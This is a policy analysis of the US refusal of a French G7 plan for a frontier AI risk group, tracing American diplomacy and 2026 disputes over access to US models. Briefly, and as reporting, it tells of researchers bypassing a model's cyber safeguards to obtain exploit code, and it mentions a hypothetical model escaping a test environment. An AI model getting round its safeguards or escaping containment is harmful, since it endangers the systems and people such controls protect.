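The missing secrecy rules would probably have worried the companies most. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. Such a version may help with an attack that the public version's safeguards would block. A company that trusts one office in Washington with it may not want to share it with officials from seven countries and the EU.

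France could have adopted an existing rule for what to disclose about the results. Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold details that would help an attacker, such as the data used in cyber tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that argument, along with advice from INESIA, France's own evaluation institute, for when time and staff are short. INESIA recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. The October conclusions did not meet that standard, because France did not set out what ministers would do if the results were bad.

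France may have been more specific in unpublished drafts. A chair who needs every member's approval tends to cut whatever any of them dislikes, so the United States may have helped create the vagueness that the official complained about. But the drafts may have been no clearer, and no reporting on the talks settles the question.

### Do G7 groups start with a full job description?

A defender of the plan could reply that the G7 often agrees on a purpose first and works out the details later. The Hiroshima AI Process is an example. G7 leaders set it up in 2023, not long after the release of ChatGPT, to study the opportunities and challenges of generative AI (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). By the end of the year it had produced a code of conduct, which included advice that developers test their models for biological threats and invest in cybersecurity.

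The code was voluntary, and the G7 still needed a way to check whether companies followed it. During Italy's presidency in 2024, the members asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* records that the OECD tested a questionnaire on 20 organisations in 10 countries between 19 July and 6 September. The OECD launched the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

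So a G7 project can begin with a loose mandate and become usable. But the Hiroshima process could leave details unsettled because it only involved companies describing their own practices in public, and no government was holding a dangerous model while the rules were being written. The French group could have settled the rank of its officials or the exact definition of a frontier model later. But if it was going to handle unreleased models or secret test results, it needed rules on access and confidentiality before it received any.

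The precedent was also slow, with more than a year passing between the code and the reporting framework. At that pace, a group agreed in October 2026 would have had its working rules in late 2027 at the earliest, by which time companies would have released several new generations of models. But American officials would have led the work of writing those rules during the US presidency of the G7 in 2027. An administration that disliked the French design could have seen that as a reason to accept a vague mandate.

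The G7 Cyber Expert Group is closer in form to what France described in October, since its members are officials who deal with cyber risks to the financial system. In a statement published by HM Treasury (2025), the group encouraged governments to follow developments in AI, work with companies and universities, and address the cyber risks early. This work requires specialists and meetings, but no laboratory. It suggests that a G7 group can stay modest, though such a group may produce only advice that governments are free to ignore.

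The United States supported other G7 groups. The G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), which all the members approved in May, welcomed the continued work of "point of contact groups" on semiconductors and digital standards and of a working group on quantum technologies. Those groups already existed, so agreeing to continue them was easier than creating one, but the approval is still hard to reconcile with a general dislike of G7 committees.

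The administration had also left much about its own Super Intelligence Force undefined. But it had some reason to want more precision from the French plan, because a president can quickly correct his own task force, while changing the terms of a G7 group requires every member's agreement.

### The network of government AI institutes

The complaint about bureaucracy depends on whether other bodies were already doing the work. The best candidate is a group of government AI institutes founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government.

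Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five G7 countries have their own seats, while Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

The United States has been central to the network from the start. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by the American standards institute NIST, credits the institute's own testing office, CAISI, with founding it. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST says CAISI takes part to advance technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The Trump administration evidently saw the network as useful to the United States and kept the country in it.

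The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* calls the network a promising place for Europeans to work with Washington. It also advises them to present their proposals as measures on cybersecurity or catastrophic risk, because the phrase "AI safety" has become politically contentious in the United States. France had followed much of this advice by October, when it put "AI security" on the agenda and listed the network among the bodies to build on, but it still did not get the joint statement.

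The network works mainly on how to test AI models. In February 2026 its members published the practices they agreed on for automated evaluations, along with questions they had not settled. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. According to AISI, it covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities, since a badly designed test can make a capable model look weak. The network was thus already doing much of what the ministers promised in May, when they spoke of making risk assessments comparable. A G7 group that set out to write its own testing methods would have repeated this work with fewer countries.

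Sharing findings about a particular model is a different task. Some institutes do cooperate on tests, as Kraus noted in 2025, and their staff may well tell each other what they find. But AISI's account of the network includes no procedure for passing secret results between governments or for warning ministers in an emergency. The institutes also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which shared methods do not provide.

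### The OECD's company reports and incident counts

The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs, has wider political support because it comes from the G7 itself and all the members commended it in May. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* explains that companies use it to describe how they manage risks, including how they report incidents and share information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the American companies that pledged to join the first round.

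Participating companies report at least once a year and attest to the accuracy of their own answers, under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD publishes the reports but does not regard listing a company as an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

This makes the framework useful for comparing what companies say about their procedures. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) compares 20 organisations' approaches to subjects including risk management, transparency and safety research. But a company may describe an excellent testing procedure without disclosing that its newest model has just performed badly under it. Even if the company did disclose the result, its next yearly report might come out long after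 the model.

The framework has also been moving away from the problem France raised. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, the day before the ministers met in Paris, to bring in more organisations, particularly small and medium-sized firms. It announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to report. By 2 October, reports from 31 organisations were public, up from 19 in the first round. That is good progress for a voluntary scheme, but a small firm that uses AI in its products is unlikely to build the kind of model the French minister had in mind.

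The OECD's work on AI incidents is closer to the other half of the French proposal. Mathias Cormann, its secretary-general, said that the average number of incidents and hazards reported in the media rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. Some of the increase may come from journalists paying more attention to AI. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* adds that the OECD has developed a common reporting framework so that countries can describe incidents consistently. All seven G7 countries belong to the OECD, and the EU takes part in its work.

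A G7 group would have had no reason to invent another set of incident categories or count the same news stories again. But a count based on media reports leaves out incidents that companies or intelligence agencies have kept quiet. It will omit many of the near misses that governments would most like to hear about, such as a model that escapes a test environment and is caught before it does any damage.

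The duplication argument is therefore strong for testing methods, company reports and public incident data, but weaker for confidential warnings about a particular model. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued five days after the Senate hearing, committed its backers to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, "building on existing frameworks". This suggests that they saw more to do on evaluation too, but it is only modest evidence against the White House, because France was not a neutral judge of whether its own project was needed.

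### A dangerous model, with and without the group

Suppose an American company finishes a closed model in March and plans to release it in May. The model turns out to be very good at breaking into software that banks in several G7 countries use to send payments.

The American government would probably find out first. NIST says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that it leads TRAINS, a task force on testing for national security risks that includes participants from more than 10 federal agencies. If the company also used the voluntary framework, the NSA would have its own view of the model. By mid-April the Americans might know exactly which payment software was at risk and have chosen some partners to help repair it.

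The other six countries would rely on whatever information the company and Washington chose to share. British testers might have seen the model if the company had let them. The French and Japanese institutes would know how to run a similar test, partly thanks to the network, but would have no model to run it on. American cybersecurity officials could warn their counterparts in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which exists partly to improve information sharing, and finance officials could do the same through the Cyber Expert Group. Both groups include the right specialists, so if the Americans used both promptly, most of the people who needed the warning would get it.

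If they did not, an Italian bank might learn of the danger in May, when criminals got hold of the model and used it to attack the bank. Journalists would report the attack, and the OECD could add it to its incident count. The company might describe its improved safeguards in its next Hiroshima report. Researchers would benefit from the OECD's count and the company's report, but both would come after the bank had lost money.

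Foreign users were similarly uninformed in June 2026, when an American order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The Associated Press reported that the order cited an unspecified national security concern. American officials may have told allied governments more in private.

Suppose the high-level group existed in the form France described in its October conclusions. In April the American representative tells the other members that a model due in May can attack a particular kind of payment software. Nobody hands over the model. Each representative warns their own country's central bank, cybersecurity agency and foreign ministry. The group asks the Americans whether the company could hold the model back until the banks have repaired their systems, and the governments agree on what to tell the public.

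Some of this would repeat existing work, since the cybersecurity agencies and financial authorities could have received the warning through their own groups. Besides the coordination France wanted, the plan would add a way to get a joint answer on the release date. Specialists in the Cyber Expert Group can work out how to protect banks, but they are not the obvious people to discuss a product launch with an AI company.

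The group would still depend on the American representative speaking up. It could not force the United States to share a classified result or the company to postpone its launch. Regular meetings would help somewhat by making it more awkward to say nothing, especially if the members had promised to report serious findings.

But the official's worry about bureaucracy was reasonable if the group was to assess models itself, as Le Hénanff's description to the senators can suggest. The company would have to give the model to a second set of testers, who would spend weeks looking for abilities that CAISI or the NSA had already measured. They would probably also need the version without safeguards. A second test would have some value, because another team might catch what the first one missed, and France would have a result that did not come from the American government. However, it would be expensive,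 and every additional copy of the model would increase the risk of theft.

The United States could also benefit from information that France shared. If the French institute discovered after a release that a simple trick removed an American model's safeguards, France would want to tell the company and Washington quickly. It could already call CAISI or use its contacts in the network. A high-level group would help if the trick was serious enough that ministers had to act before the engineers had finished checking it.

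The useful part of the plan probably needed only a named official in each government, a secure way to reach them, and a shared understanding of which findings justify a call. The G7 could have attached this to its existing digital working group, or set it up as another of the contact groups that the United States had welcomed in May. That would have addressed much of the objection about bureaucracy, but France would have had to give up joint assessment of the models. Neither Le Hénanff nor the White House official is reported to have mentioned such a compromise.

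## How does the refusal compare with earlier American positions?

During the first Trump administration, the White House had also called a French-backed G7 project on AI unnecessary bureaucracy. In December 2018 France and Canada announced an international panel to study how AI affects people and economies. They modelled it on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and wanted the G7 to set it up. Just over a year later they had renamed it the Global Partnership on AI, and the United States was the only G7 member still refusing to join, according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*.

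American officials feared that the partnership would be too cautious and hold back AI. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that it could be "too heavy-handed". She also thought it would duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and principles that the United States had endorsed. The official who complained to Politico about bureaucracy in 2026 also offered an alternative, the Super Intelligence Force, but it serves only one government, unlike the OECD.

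The Americans objected to what the partnership might recommend. It could not have regulated companies, and its advice would not have bound any government.

The United States changed its position within months and joined the partnership at its launch on 28 May 2020, after negotiations that altered the group's scope. Michael Kratsios, then the chief technology officer, said the United States had worked hard to make clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", according to Press Trust of India's *US Joins G7 Artificial Intelligence Group to Counter China*. Kratsios also wanted democratic countries to agree on principles that would counter China's use of AI for surveillance. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an opinion piece published the day before the launch, made the same argument and noted that the United States was chairing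 the G7 that year.

The timing in 2026 was similar to that in 2019. Cédric O, the French digital minister, had raised the partnership with Kratsios in Washington in December 2019, just before the United States took the G7 chair. Le Hénanff proposed new talks for December 2026, when the United States would again be about to take the chair. Kratsios was back in the White House as the president's science adviser, although there is no report that he took part in the talks on the French plan.

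### Paris, February 2025

The second Trump administration made its first big decision of this kind at the Paris AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

Reuters reported that the Americans did not immediately explain why. CSIS, an American think tank, wrote that they reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, which reposts a press report, attributes the point about multilateralism to an official from a signatory country who attended the talks. So part of the explanation came from another government in 2025, as it did in 2026. The reported objection is plausible, since one of the statement's priorities was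 to strengthen international cooperation to promote "coordination in international governance".

Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is better evidence of the administration's general outlook. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). He was setting out overall AI policy, so the speech does not show which sentences of the statement the Americans could not accept.

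Britain's reasons were closer to what the White House said about the French plan in 2026. A British spokesperson said the Paris statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not properly address harder questions about national security. Yet Britain went on to coordinate the network of government AI institutes, which shows that a government can reject a French text as vague and still want to cooperate on testing AI. The White House official's complaint therefore does not by itself show that the White House dislikes international cooperation.

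### Montréal, December 2025

Kratsios took a milder position when he opened a meeting of G7 technology ministers in Montréal on 9 December 2025. Fox News reported that he told them to avoid "undue regulatory burdens" on innovators, but added that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver the full benefits of AI. He said governments needed some rules to earn the public's trust. The White House told Fox News that it wanted these rules to be sector-specific and fitted to each country's priorities.

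The declaration the ministers issued that day is more relevant to the comparison because it shows the same administration agreeing to new G7 groups. The ministers reported that they had launched an AI Network for officials who lead the use of AI in government and set up a pilot working group on quantum technologies (G7, 2025). They also reconvened a group on research security. The declaration is therefore another sign, besides the American approval of existing contact groups in May 2026, that Washington could accept G7 committees.

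The new groups had uncontroversial jobs, though, and neither had to say whether an American company's product was safe. The AI Network was building a catalogue of AI tools that governments could share, partly to avoid duplicating each other's work. The quantum group was to discuss research, commercial uses and the effects on society.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The administration made its best-known statement on the subject at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He added that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control".

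Kratsios argued that AI policy had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He thought a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protected established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned governments against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". An international group would have difficulty avoiding both objections, since it would look symbolic if it had no power and like a loss of sovereignty if it did.

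The United States signed the New Delhi declaration and is number 86 on the list of endorsers published with it (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The timing may have caused some confusion about whether it had signed. Kratsios spoke on Friday 20 February, and AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported his remarks that day. The declaration was published late on Saturday with both American and Chinese support, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

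The text contained little that Kratsios would object to. The signatories promised to respect national sovereignty and favoured "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. They took note of several new international platforms, including a network of institutions that use AI in science, and described them as voluntary. One of the platforms, the Trusted AI Commons, collects technical tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use. So the United States could endorse shared resources for making AI trustworthy one day after its delegation head had rejected global governance. Kratsios evidently used "global governance" to mean something narrower than joint work on AI in general.

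### The forums of summer and autumn 2026

In New Delhi, Kratsios had criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "general atmosphere of fear". The United States still took part in its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this as participation "at the working level". Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, gave a speech about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Attending a discussion commits a government to very little, so this is weak evidence of support for the UN's work, but it shows that the administration did not boycott every forum it disliked.

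The Evian leaders' statement in June, which the United States approved, is stronger evidence. According to Tanner and colleagues, incident sharing was one of the main subjects of the AI discussions there. The Americans had therefore known for months that other G7 members cared about incident sharing, which was half of what France later proposed.

At a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, the United States pressed the other members to avoid new AI rules, as Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) reported. The next day it got a consensus statement, which China also backed. The ministers agreed on pro-innovation policy and workforce development, among other things, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

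Then, on 20 September, American and Chinese economic officials discussed setting up a channel for communicating about AI, ahead of a summit between their leaders that week. Euronews' *Les États-Unis et la Chine veulent instaurer un "dialogue IA"* (2026) says the two sides wanted to talk about shared concerns. A channel between two governments needs no common assessment of anyone's models and no text that seven countries have approved, and each side can decide on the day what to tell the other. This may explain why the Trump administration would seek one with its main rival and turn down a group of allies a month later. The September talks are also evidence only that officials wanted a channel, not that they had a working one.

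Trump himself was less interested in new arrangements. Gold noted that Trump's call that month to leave AI alone put him at odds even with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. So the president's public position did not always match his officials' diplomacy.

### What separates the accepted texts from the rejected ones?

| Proposal or text | American decision | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, 2019 | Refused | An international body to study AI and give non-binding advice |
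| Global Partnership on AI, 2020 | Joined | The same project, explicitly without a role in setting standards or policy |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Principles for inclusive AI; coordination in international governance |
| G7 ministers, Montréal, December 2025 | Approved | AI adoption; new groups on government AI and quantum technology |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Approved | Wider access to AI; voluntary platforms and shared tools |
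| G7 ministers, Paris, May 2026 | Approved | Talks on making risk assessment methods comparable |
| Evian leaders' statement, June 2026 | Approved | Information sharing on frontier model risks, mainly in finance |
| G20 ministers, September 2026 | Approved | Pro-innovation policy and workforce development |
| French plan, October 2026 | Refused | A high-level group on frontier models, risks and incidents |

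The United States joined a standing body in 2020 and agreed to new G7 groups in 2025. It also created Pax Silica, an international grouping to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, which began in December 2025 and had 24 signatories by the following summer, according to Tanner and colleagues. These decisions do not fit a general objection to standing bodies. A better, narrower explanation is that Washington avoids bodies that might influence how governments treat AI companies. This fits the change in the Global Partnership's mandate, and it would also explain the rejection of the French group if American officials expected its assessments to lead to joint demands on developers.

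American officials complained most often about regulation, but none of the three rejected proposals would have regulated anybody. The Paris statement was non-binding, the Global Partnership could only give advice, and France's October conclusions gave the high-level group no power over companies. At most, the administration was worried about regulation that might follow. That worry was reasonable, since governments often turn shared principles into law later. But it should also have applied to the May declaration, in which the ministers promised to work towards comparable risk assessments, because regulators would find such assessments very useful.

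The United States also accepted the May declaration and belongs to the network of AI institutes, so it did not object to all cooperation on testing. But both deal with testing methods, and France also wanted governments to share findings about the models themselves. Of the texts the United States accepted, the Evian statement comes closest to that kind of sharing. The United States may have objected to G7 governments jointly assessing particular American models. This would explain the refusal of the French plan well, but no earlier proposal in the table included such assessments, so only one case supports it. It also cannot explain why the United States refused the Paris statement.

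The identity of the other parties does not explain the American positions well. China signed both the Paris statement, which the United States rejected, and the New Delhi declaration, which it accepted. All three refusals concerned projects that France had started or hosted, but the United States also accepted the May and Evian texts, which came out of the French presidency. Whether the United States is in charge may matter somewhat more. It joined the Global Partnership while chairing the G7, hosted the G20 ministers, and leads Pax Silica. Yet it also accepted texts drafted under Canadian and Indian leadership, so control of the process was not a requirement.

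The texts also treat danger differently. Kraus points out that the statement on AI and prosperity that G7 leaders approved in June 2025 did not contain the word "safety". The New Delhi signatories mentioned security briefly, in a text mostly about access and growth. France's October conclusions, by contrast, raised the possibility of losing control of a model, a risk that neither the Montréal nor the New Delhi text mentions. Kratsios had told the UN Security Council that worrying about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, was an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

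The wording on loss of control might therefore have been a reason to reject the whole joint statement, including the parts unrelated to the high-level group. However, neither Le Hénanff nor the White House official is reported to have mentioned the wording, and France could have removed it more easily than the group itself.

### Doctrine or bargaining?

Some analysts think the administration was following a settled doctrine. CSIS's analysis of the UN dialogue concludes from Kratsios's remarks that he wanted to minimise the role of international bodies altogether, and links this to his doubts about large-scale risks. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* interprets Vance's Paris speech similarly but approves of it as a coherent case for letting companies innovate without asking permission.

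In August 2025, Kraus predicted that the administration would resist international talks with "regulatory undertones" because it would see them as another foreign constraint on American technology companies. He cited the White House's AI Action Plan, which warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy and criticised "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". But in May 2026 the United States joined the rest of the G7 in praising the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, the sort of document the plan seemed to criticise.

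Kraus also warned against attributing everything to Trump. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI models, and argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete. France's position had changed considerably by the time it proposed the high-level group.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests there is more room for negotiation. It infers from the American signature in New Delhi that the administration might accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while still rejecting binding rules and new governance bodies. MeriTalk explains the signature more simply, saying that the text matched what the administration already believed. The French plan fell partly into both of Brookings' categories. It was voluntary and non-binding, which should have made it acceptable, but it also proposed a new group that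 the Americans could regard as a governance body.

The doctrine explains the language of the refusals well, and the 2026 complaint about bureaucracy could have come from any of Kratsios's speeches. It is less useful for predicting what the United States would sign. The decisions since 2019 look more like bargaining by officials with strong and fairly stable dislikes, who would sign a text once the other side had removed the parts they objected to.

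On that view, the Global Partnership is the most useful precedent for France, but not an especially encouraging one. In 2020 the other members won American support by making clear that their group would set no standards and make no policy. France's October conclusions already gave the high-level group neither role, so France had little more to concede on either point. It could still have dropped the group's role in assessing the models, but such assessment had never been at issue in the dispute over the Global Partnership.

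## Did control over access to American models play a part?

The idea that the United States rejected the French plan in order to control who sees American models is an inference from how the Trump administration handled those models between June and October 2026. No official is known to have given this reason. The idea arises because a group of governments can test a model only if someone gives them access to it, and most frontier models are American. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in July that a few companies in the United States and China do most of the advanced development, and that it was unclear on what terms even Britain would get access.

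Le Hénanff told French senators that the group would assess the most advanced models, and an American negotiator who heard the same description could have expected requests for access to follow. If the Americans rejected the plan over access, they were guarding against possible future requests, because France's October conclusions did not ask anyone to hand over a model.

### June: an order against foreign users

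On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

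The directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained what had prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models it had compared. If Anthropic was right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did little to deny them this particular ability.

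The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports, based on a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the American government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to that government. France later wanted governments to share this kind of information, which went to Washington first under Lutnick's terms. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

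The June order is poor evidence of hostility to foreign testers, though. Britain's testing body, AISI, and the American government had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and the finding that alarmed officials came from an American company.

### Who counts as a trusted partner?

The G7 leaders met at Evian three days after the order. Several delegations discussed wider access with the Americans, mainly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner, as The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported. The proposal would let selected "trusted partners" use the advanced models despite the restrictions. One diplomat said the partners might be countries or companies.

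The difference would have mattered to France because, if the partners were companies, a French bank could use Mythos to repair its systems while the government's own testers had no access to the model. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some that provide healthcare, power and water. The scheme would therefore have restored much of the access foreigners had just lost, but Washington would have chosen who got it.

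The EU was seeking access to Mythos to study its implications, a purpose close to testing. President Emmanuel Macron wanted wider access so that Europe could defend its infrastructure, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. The article describes the scheme as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. A White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and would address the security concerns. The coverage does not mention any published criteria for becoming a partner.

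### GPT-5.6 and the lists of early users

In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. The national cyber director's office and the White House science office wanted the model to go first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, it was the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

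OpenAI agreed, although Sam Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred way of releasing models in the long term. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. OpenAI fully launched the model on 9 July. Unlike the June order, the request did not single out foreigners. Most Americans had to wait too, so security is a more likely motive here than keeping the model from allies.

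CNBC then reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who got early access to their cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, and one source expected it to decide which companies could have new models.

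A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said companies took part voluntarily. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes the official at greater length, adding that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The denial and the report may both be accurate, since the June order gave companies a reason to clear their lists with Washington even if no rule required it. But the public evidence consists of accounts from two unnamed people and a denial from one unnamed official, so outsiders can't tell how firm the arrangement was.

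France wanted developers to work with the group voluntarily. But if CNBC was right, a developer willing to show the group an unreleased model might have needed the US government's agreement first. That would have given the United States a veto over the testing whether or not it joined the group.

### September: Britain has to wait

Britain had the most to lose from such a policy. AISI had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to test their models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Reuters that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model.

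The first exception was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time, while similar American organisations had access. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to bring in more partners in the US and abroad. AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that month, so The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said this could be a single decision rather than a policy.

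On 24 September Politico reported a broader request: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Its sources were one person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. This step is therefore better sourced than the July one.

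Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. AISI could have used the public version of any that were already on general sale. But it stood to lose early access, and perhaps the versions with fewer safeguards that testers often need.

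The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. It also wanted the first look "because they're American companies", and the official called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

The first reason applies only until the Americans have finished their repairs, but the second is permanent and would apply to nearly every model that a G7 group might want to examine. Still, the second reason was about who tested first, and the official did not rule out British testing afterwards. The claim that this was standing policy is also hard to reconcile with Fable 5, whose safeguards AISI and the Americans both tested before launch, unless the Americans started earlier.

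As Le Hénanff described it, the request to France followed the same order. This resemblance is the best evidence that the two decisions were connected, but nobody has reported that the same officials handled both.

### The American case for testing first

Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Whoever gets such a model first can repair those flaws or exploit them. A government that has to protect power stations and military networks therefore has good reason to want the first few weeks of access for its own defenders. Each additional office with access also gives foreign spies another target. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

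Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, set out part of this case on 1 October, a week after the report that his office had made the request about Britain. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States has a significant lead and that China follows quickly, relying "quite a bit" on distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In July, Kratsios had accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of doing this with Fable. Cairncross therefore wanted companies to protect their technology during development. He is not reported to have mentioned AISI.

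Some support for caution about access comes from Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, who has no obvious interest in shutting British testers out. He told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversary from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If the companies cannot protect a model, it is reasonable to be careful about who else gets it.

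But Irving was talking about the companies, and a thief who can break into Anthropic doesn't need to go through a British official. Neither does someone attempting distillation, which only requires putting enough questions to a public product. Security is therefore a strong reason to let American testers start early, but a weaker one for making AISI wait until they have finished. Making AISI wait also carries risks, because British organisations need time to repair their systems too.

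A head start also matters less when competitors are close behind. On the day of CNBC's July report, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, who had opposed heavier testing in the spring, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He worried that American restrictions would slow American companies while the rest of the world ignored them. If he was right, Washington had reason to loosen its own controls, but not necessarily to add a G7 group.

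### The European worry about dependence

The June order made no exception for allies, and organisations that had been scanning their systems with Mythos lost access without notice. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut them off a "kill switch", and Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) said the episode confirmed fears that Europeans already had.

The restrictions lasted only 18 days, after which Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide. But Lutnick has the right to reimpose them, so a European government can't count on having the model. If it relies on an American product to defend its hospitals or power grid, it also needs a plan for losing access. Al Majalla points out that Europe already depends on American cloud services and chips. Building large computing centres in Europe would only partly reduce this dependence, because they would probably still need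 chips from American companies such as Nvidia.

Europeans depend on the United States both for the models and for knowledge of whether they are safe. A government that can't test an American model has to accept the US government's word that it is safe, and the US government wants its companies to sell the model. Even if American testers are honest, they may concentrate on risks to American systems.

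The high-level group would have helped much more with this second kind of dependence than with the first, because a test report cannot bring back a model that Washington has withdrawn. If American officials suspected that requests to test a model are hard to separate from requests to use it, they had some reason to. At Evian, the EU wanted Mythos for study and Macron wanted it for defence, and granting either request would have given Europeans the model. Washington had kept the choice of trusted partners to itself, and American officials could have seen a G7 assessment group as a way for the other members to take part in that choice. This is perhaps the most plausible way for the access dispute to have influenced the refusal, but it remains a guess about what the officials thought.

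### October: Washington changes its mind about Britain

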